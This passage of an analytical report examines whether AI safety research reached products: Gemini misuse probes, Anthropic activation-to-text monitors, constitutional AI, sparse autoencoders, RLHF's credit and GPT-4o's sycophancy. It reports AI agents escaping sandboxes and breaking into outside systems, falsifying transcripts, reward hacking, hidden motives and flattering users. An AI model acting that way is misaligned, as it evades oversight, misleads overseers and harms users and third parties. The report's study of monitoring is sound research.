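The clearest case of a technique running in a product comes from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

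A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of its network, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The simplest probe takes the activations from one layer near the middle, gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j + b

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation of token j, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from requests labelled harmful or harmless. If the score is above a threshold, the system can intervene. The probe adds very little computation because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. Running every request through a second language model of similar size could double the cost of serving users.

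Averaging a probe's token scores works poorly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful token typically scores 4, a harmless one scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A request with ten tokens of each kind averages 1.5, so the probe flags it. Adding 100,000 harmless tokens of code lowers the average to almost −1, and the probe misses the request. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, and programmers paste in whole projects.

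An attention probe, which learns which tokens deserve the most weight, had much the same weakness. Using only the highest-scoring token makes a false alarm more likely with every additional harmless token. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This prevents the rest of the input from diluting a harmful passage and makes one odd token less likely to cause a false alarm.

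| Detector | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token (one version) | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

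Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

As with the airline's chatbot, a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, it would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold.

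They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the easy cases and passes the others to a language model. It uses two thresholds:

1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system treats the request as harmless.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system treats it as harmful.
3. If the score is in between, a language model reads the request and decides.

A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as accurate and much cheaper. Kramár and colleagues also describe a setting that sends 8% of requests to Flash. If those requests were of average length, this would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The saving depends on where the developer sets the thresholds and which requests fall between them.

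The selected probe missed 26% of test conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns. Kramár and colleagues also write that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how much harm the probes prevent when people use Gemini.

The case is strong evidence that safety research reached a product, but mixed evidence that concern about existential risk was the reason. Five of the seven researchers also signed a December 2025 post on the strategy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and in a companion post the team wrote that it does this work because it is "highly concerned about existential risks". But the methods are older. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, and cascades to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones,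 who wanted computers to detect faces quickly. Google would also have had good reason to stop people from using Gemini for cyberattacks even if nobody there had worried about extinction.

The probes also address an easier problem than the one that most worries researchers who fear loss of control. They detect harmful requests from users, while those researchers want to detect a model that is itself pursuing a harmful aim. A year earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed real-time monitoring for unsafe thinking inside models as an open problem, and a good detector of requests about cyberattacks doesn't solve it.

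### Translating internal states into text

A probe answers one question that researchers chose in advance. Anthropic has developed a tool for cases in which they don't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of a language model to describe its activations in ordinary English. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers judged each description by whether another copy could use it to recover the activation:

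1. They take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The researchers measured accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

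FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they still lost a fair amount of information.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the text is true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's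 internal state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, so the method belongs in the testing grade. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. The descriptions contained repeated references to the user's supposed native language well before the model used it. In one Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

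This is a good example of a tool from long-term safety research helping with an ordinary product defect. It is weaker evidence that the research was needed, since an engineer might have found the same data by searching for questions and answers in different languages. Others may also have developed the method anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related approach at about the same time, although Anthropic developed it at a much larger scale and tested it in audits.

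The team also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor using the method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The relative improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the motive affected dozens of behaviours.

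The descriptions can be wrong. In the rhyme experiment, one of them mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch an error like this by reading the original conversation, but they can't easily check a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a partial solution, a system that generates example texts that should strongly produce a given internal state. Researchers can then test these texts on the model.

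The other big limitation is compute. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens. In May 2026 Anthropic considered this impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that, by December, tools that translate internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This supports a running grade, though a weaker one than for the Gemini probes, because a monitor that only backs up other safeguards may add little to what they already catch. Given how much compute the method takes, the monitors presumably read only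 some of the activations or use versions that need less.

Lindsey also explained why the team had changed its priorities. For years it had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts, which proved difficult. It now puts more weight on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that Claude models have taken harmful actions on real computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to them.

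This change makes uptake more likely but transfer harder to establish. If a monitor built for today's Claude models improves them, only the part of the improvement that came from the older, long-term programme would count as transfer, and that part is hard to isolate when the same people did both kinds of work.

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is an older technique that changes the model itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* dates the paper to December 2022 and describes the method as giving a model explicit values from a written constitution, instead of leaving them implicit in large numbers of human ratings. In the first of two training stages, the model writes an answer, criticises it according to a principle in the constitution and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the improved answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers according to the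 principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in RLHF.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and two months later published the constitution used to train it, so the technique belongs in the training grade. The paper began from the idea that people will need AI to help supervise other AI as models become more capable, which fits the long-term motive. But replacing human raters with a model also saves money and lets a company revise its chatbot's values without collecting new ratings, and both benefits would appeal to a company with no interest in existential risk.

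Anthropic later used the same idea to build constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In February 2025 it reported that a prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of expert attempts to find a general way around it. It also reported that newer versions rarely refused harmless requests and added only moderately to running costs. Refusal rates and running costs matter for judging net benefit, because a filter that blocked everything would also have withstood the experts' attempts.

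### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders received far more attention from interpretability researchers than probes did, but they have a weaker record of practical use. Researchers developed them because a single neuron in a neural network often seems to react to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one understandable concept, such as deception or a programming error.

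Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In a March 2025 post, the team reported that ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from their training examples. Probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because a developer choosing a safeguard for a product could use either method and would have no reason to choose the less accurate one.

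The results contributed to a broader change of strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also argued for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nobody can yet test a method on the future systems it is for, so he argues that researchers need a proxy task, a problem in today's models that resembles the future one and has a measurable result. Without one, they may spend years improving explanations that look convincing but have no practical use. One success he cites is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers altered the model's internal states to correct for its ability to recognise tests (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

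The companion post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposes use in production as one of these proxy tasks, arguing that real users, or at least people outside interpretability, provide strong feedback. If more researchers work this way, uptake will become a goal of research on future risks instead of a by-product. But they might also drop a method that performs worse than a simple probe now and would have worked better on a more capable model. The team accepts that some exploratory work has no immediate use, but wants even that work to have a plausible route to being useful.

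Sparse autoencoders have done better in other settings. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had teams search a specially trained model for a hidden objective, then compared eight auditing techniques. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a summary of that month's research, analysing sparse-autoencoder features was one of the two most effective techniques. The comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers already knew the answer when they made it. Still, the two results are compatible, since a probe is better when the developer knows what to detect and has labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of concepts may help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

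Some researchers doubt that neural networks are as tangled as the case for sparse autoencoders assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, argues that much of the apparent tangle came from fixable flaws in early models and weak tools for studying them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how useful ordinary neurons are without additional training. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

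### Other techniques that developers did not use

Interpretability has had less documented use in training than in testing and monitoring. Researchers have tried removing unwanted concepts from a model's internal states while it learns. Google DeepMind's team explains in the companion post that such methods have trouble reaching products because they would require significant changes to companies' training systems and must work better than collecting better data, which is much simpler.

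A company can also have a technique in use but not apply it where it would have helped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its deployed monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running on those agents. Henry also searched the reports by OpenAI and by METR, an outside evaluator, and found no mention of interpretability in either. The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

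The agents used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell, so this was not a failure of a deployed system. It does illustrate a problem with the running grade. Because the grade describes one use of a technique in one place, a developer can truthfully report that it runs a monitor even when large parts of its work are unmonitored.

### The five problems of 2016

All the cases so far are known because somebody used the technique or publicly gave it up. To avoid that bias, one can take a list of research problems written before anyone knew the outcomes and check each one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, is a convenient choice because it lists five problems.

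The paper illustrated the problems with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because it earns its reward for seeing no mess.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn what its owner wants even though the owner can't check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
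- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

For each problem, the table gives the highest grade of any technique aimed at it, whether or not the technique came from the 2016 paper. The grades are the author's judgement as of December 2026.

| Problem | Grade | Basis for the grade | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Testing | Anthropic tests whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code | Claude models still take harmful actions to complete narrow tasks |
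| Reward hacking | Training | Anthropic trains Claude with a method that limits the damage from reward hacking | The problem is growing among AI agents |
| Scalable oversight | Running | Constitutional AI and automated monitors reduce the need for human checking | The limits of many monitors are poorly understood |
| Safe exploration | None found | Isolating agents from real systems is mostly ordinary computer security | Isolation has failed in tests |
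| Distributional shift | Running | The Gemini probes work on much longer inputs than their training examples | They miss many harmful conversations that develop over several turns |

The grade for side effects would be lower if it covered only the solutions proposed in the 2016 paper. One was to penalise a system for changing its surroundings more than necessary, but no developer appears to have documented using such a penalty in a product. The problem itself has become more pressing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of two alignment issues behind recent incidents.

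In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers described inoculation prompting, a technique for reducing reward hacking. During training, they instruct the model to cheat on tasks where cheating is possible, so that it doesn't learn to cheat without being asked. Anthropic wrote the following month that it had begun using the technique to train Claude. Detection of reward hacking is less advanced. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect it in real time, but Goodfire is an interpretability company describing its own research, and a working detector isn't evidence that any developer uses it.

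Scalable oversight has the most convincing record. A cascade that sends only uncertain requests to an expensive judge directly helps an owner who can't check everything. The harder problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors remains open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

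Safe exploration was the hardest to grade. Developers try to keep agents in isolated environments where mistakes do no harm, and the 2016 paper recommended simulation. But isolating untrusted software is a much older practice, so counting it as uptake of safety research would be generous. Isolation also depends on correct configuration. In one set of tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, a misconfigured environment gave Claude models internet access, and they broke into real computer systems.

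Distributional shift gets a high grade but is probably the weakest evidence of transfer. Critch gave this kind of robustness a low score for neglect. For example, Google could hardly have used a Gemini probe that missed 99% of harmful requests in long inputs, so its engineers would have had to solve the problem somehow.

The results look better than they should for two reasons. Each problem is broad enough that almost any related technique earns it a grade, and a list of specific methods from 2016 would have a much lower success rate. Amodei and Olah also went on to help found Anthropic, where they could put their own priorities into practice, so the group is not a random sample of safety research. It is also unclear whether existential risk motivated the paper. Several of its six authors have worried publicly about extreme risks from AI, but they deliberately wrote about accidents in general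 and argued that people can take accidents seriously without considering extreme scenarios.

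## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the question of credit

RLHF is the strongest candidate for transfer. Several of the researchers who developed it for language models were worried about future AI, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. The evidence for motive and uptake is good. It is much less clear what would have happened without this research, and people who all fear extinction from AI disagree about that in unusual detail.

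### How the method works

A newly trained language model predicts how a piece of text will continue. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of this kind, into InstructGPT, which tries to do what the user asks. They used three steps:

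1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each request and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

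The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is assumed to be:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Suppose the airline's chatbot writes two answers to a question about refunds. Answer A explains the airline's policy and scores 2, while answer B is vague and scores 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 50%, and if A scored 3 points higher than B, it would be 95%.

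Training adjusts the scores to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if a contractor chooses A and 1.31 if the contractor chooses B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per request.

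In the third step, the model could learn to write strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, p_old is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.46, which reduces the reward for an answer that scored 2 to 1.54.

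### From robots to summaries

Most of these ingredients came from outside AI safety. The preference formula dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and Elo chess ratings use a similar idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) lists many earlier attempts to train machines from human ratings or rankings, and says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014.

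Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make the approach work on much harder tasks. Akrour's systems had at most four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

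Christiano and colleagues had mixed motives. They connected the difficulty of specifying goals to concerns about misaligned AI, and cited Bostrom's work. They also wanted to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks, which any researcher in the field might have wanted.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When asked to continue stories in a particular style, the model trained on 5,000 comparisons was preferred to the original at least 86% of the time. It did less well at summarizing, where even with 60,000 comparisons it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that it was exploiting a shortcut, since some contractors judged accuracy quickly by checking for copied text.

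A group in Germany and Israel was working on much the same thing. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries, using the same preference formula, and then used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. In a small test on 20 articles, people compared its summaries with those of a summariser trained on a standard automatic reward. They preferred the new version for 75% of the articles and the standard one for 15%. The researchers suggested trying the idea on translation and dialogue next.

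Böhm and colleagues presented their work as ordinary language research, partly funded by the German Research Foundation, and did not cite the 2017 paper. Ziegler and colleagues described Böhm's work as concurrent with their own. They also cited earlier uses of human feedback in translation and dialogue, and adopted a method from Natasha Jaques and colleagues that penalizes a model for drifting too far from the original model. This is good evidence that others could have combined the same methods, although Böhm's German and Israeli team worked on a much smaller scale and mainly trained its system to select sentences.

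Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) produced the first impressive result with language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The model trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of its advantage, but not most of it. Stiennon and colleagues said that longer-term concerns about misalignment partly motivated their methods.

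### What InstructGPT improved

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers asked GPT-3 to do. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

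That result made the method famous, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The small model had gone through all three steps and GPT-3 through none, so some of the improvement came from imitating the contractors' answers. The summary experiment isolated the effect better, because its larger model had also received supervised training for the task.

The table compares InstructGPT with GPT-3. The first two rows are for models of equal size.

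| Test | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Overall preference when GPT-3's prompt includes examples | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Inventing facts when the answer should use only the supplied text | 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic output after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic output without such a request | About the same |
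| Toxic output after a request to be toxic | Much more |
| Bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

The evidence on truthfulness is also mixed. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant". Although people preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger, it did slightly worse on this test than the GPT-3 model of the same size from which it was trained.

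Much of this follows from what the researchers rewarded. During training, they told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. The models usually followed such requests, which the researchers considered the models' greatest limitation. In their tests, the model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but people liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short or made little sense.

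Still, users got a much better product, and training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process limited the "alignment tax", a loss of ability on other tasks, but the model remained worse than GPT-3 at translation and some reading tests.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that InstructGPT models were now the default for OpenAI's paying developers. OpenAI called this the first application of its alignment research to its product. According to a footnote, the deployed versions used the same feedback data but a slightly different training method, so the announcement is weaker evidence for the exact three-step recipe than it first appears. The evidence for ChatGPT is clearer, because John Schulman, who led its creation,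 confirmed in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team had used reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues also said they wanted methods that would work on future systems, and they described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman AI. The motive for this work and its adoption are therefore about as well documented as one could hope.

### Days or billions of dollars

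In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against other safety researchers who thought it had done more harm than good. He had expected from the start that simple RLHF would have problems with very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge everything such systems do. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in improving on it. He intended RLHF to remove that objection and lead to harder research.

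On this account, better chatbots were a useful by-product. Christiano also argued that the work hardly accelerated AI, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and because someone else was increasingly certain to develop RLHF as its commercial value grew. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

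Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. He also argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company and presented two language models trained with RLHF before ChatGPT's launch, GopherCite in March 2022 and the chatbot Sparrow in September 2022.

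Christiano replied that ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in having a much better underlying model, training for conversation, and a simple website that anyone could use. Comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models from 2022, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations.

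The two estimates are closer than "a few days" and "$10 billion" suggest. Habryka assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that figure. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which makes his estimate for RLHF at least four to eight weeks. All these numbers are rough guesses, but Christiano and Habryka disagree about whether RLHF sped up AI by days or by a month or two.

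### Which facts would decide it

The dispute depends partly on how much reinforcement learning adds to supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two at the same model size, and people preferred the RLHF model's answers about 73% of the time. That is a larger difference than "nearly as well" suggests. But people can clearly prefer one product and still be willing to use the other, so the figure doesn't show how many users ChatGPT would have lost without RLHF.

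The supervised model may also have been weaker than a company's best alternative. Schulman told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to reproduce ChatGPT. He thought a developer could have come "pretty close" by having people edit the model's own answers and retraining it over several rounds, though this would have been non-trivial and a bit more like reinforcement learning. His account supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed, but it also gives some support to Habryka's view that the substitute was not easy to find.

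Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. It became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023, and he thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF. Another participant in the discussion blamed poor supervised training, because the chatbot repeated itself in a way that models with better supervised training did not. Both explanations rested on guesses about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the example is weak evidence. A better test would train copies of the same model with each method, spend the same amount on human labour for each, and let similar groups of users try the results.

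Credit also depends on whether other teams were close to developing RLHF. Böhm and colleagues, who did not share OpenAI's long-term motive, had the central idea in 2019. Putting it into practice required paying for thousands of comparisons and getting reinforcement learning to work on a large model. Before ChatGPT's launch, DeepMind had done both with Sparrow, which it had not released to the public. Google had built the conversational models Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman described them as better suited to fun than to practical tasks.

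Independent developers are hard to identify because researchers move between companies. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF team for language models, left for DeepMind and worked on GopherCite and Sparrow, and several of his former colleagues founded Anthropic. DeepMind's and Anthropic's RLHF models are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without the original group. It is also unclear whether Schulman counts as independent. Christiano thought that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, but Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI.

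RLHF may also have encouraged the development of larger language models. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, Dario Amodei said they scaled up the models because smaller ones "weren't smart enough" to do RLHF on. Another founder said the scaling work was also meant to help forecast AI trends. Christiano, too, thought the best argument against his group's record was safety researchers' involvement in training language models, and that RLHF itself mattered less. If larger models would have come much later without these researchers, even Habryka's estimate might be too low. But companies had strong reasons of their own to build larger models, so here too it is unclear how much difference the researchers made.

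### Credit as time gained

If someone else would eventually have developed RLHF, its researchers earn credit only for the time gained, as with the airline's probe. A simple estimate is:

credit = time gained × benefit per year over the next-best method

Suppose the airline's chatbot makes 2,000 false promises per million conversations without any special training, 700 with good supervised training and 500 with RLHF. These rates are invented. At a million conversations a month, the number of false promises that RLHF prevents depends on two assumptions:

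| Without RLHF, the firm would have used | RLHF came one year sooner | RLHF came five years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| Good supervised training | 2,400 | 12,000 |

The largest number is more than 37 times the smallest, even though the chatbot behaves identically in every case. Someone who compares RLHF with an untrained model and assumes a five-year head start will get an impressive result, but both assumptions need evidence.

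A five-year head start is hard to believe, because Böhm and colleagues had most of the method in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, and GPT-3 gave companies a much stronger reason to make language models easier to use. One or two years seems more plausible for a widely used product, though nobody has measured it. The bottom row is a better guide than the top one, because companies had supervised training and would not have sold an untrained chatbot for long.

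The same calculation applies to harm, so more credit also means more blame. Christiano can claim more credit than blame without contradicting himself only by counting the harder alignment research that RLHF made possible, which is separate from the product. That research may well be valuable, but it would benefit future systems and so would not be an example of transfer.

### The flattering GPT-4o

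RLHF can also make a deployed system worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. OpenAI's researchers had seen milder versions. The 2019 model copied sentences because contractors trusted copied text, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility.

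On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

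OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent the mistake. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but their approval was a poor check on a model that had learned to give answers that users approve of. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

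The episode is clear evidence that optimising for human approval can harm users, but weaker evidence against the original research. OpenAI chose to add the new reward, and its older rewards had been restraining the flattery. If the research brought RLHF into products only one or two years sooner, companies would have had it by 2025 anyway, and the researchers would deserve neither blame for this failure nor credit for what RLHF did well that year. If the research brought it forward by five years, they would deserve some of both.

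### What remains of RLHF in 2026

The basic structure of InstructGPT's training is still used, but human preferences are now only one source of reward. In its 2025 account of GPT-4o, OpenAI described supervised training on ideal answers written by people or other models, followed by reinforcement learning with many reward signals. These measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. When a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward without a model of human preferences. Anthropic's constitutional AI had already replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgements.

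In 2026, RLHF is therefore best understood as one part of a larger training process. Its share is hard to estimate because a model's behaviour depends strongly on how the rewards are weighted, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights. This also makes credit harder to assign. A current model's polite tone may come from human rankings and its programming skill from automatic tests, even though the same reinforcement learning stage produces both.

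## Telling safer models from more capable ones

People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but people tend to prefer a more capable model whether or not it is safer. Once a company uses a safety technique, someone therefore has to check whether it made the model safer, more capable, or both. Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what a general gain in capability would bring. Measuring it requires estimating how much safer the model would have become from the capability gain alone.

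### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They used the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their method has four steps:

1. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
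2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.
3. Calculate this sum for each model and use it as the model's capability score.
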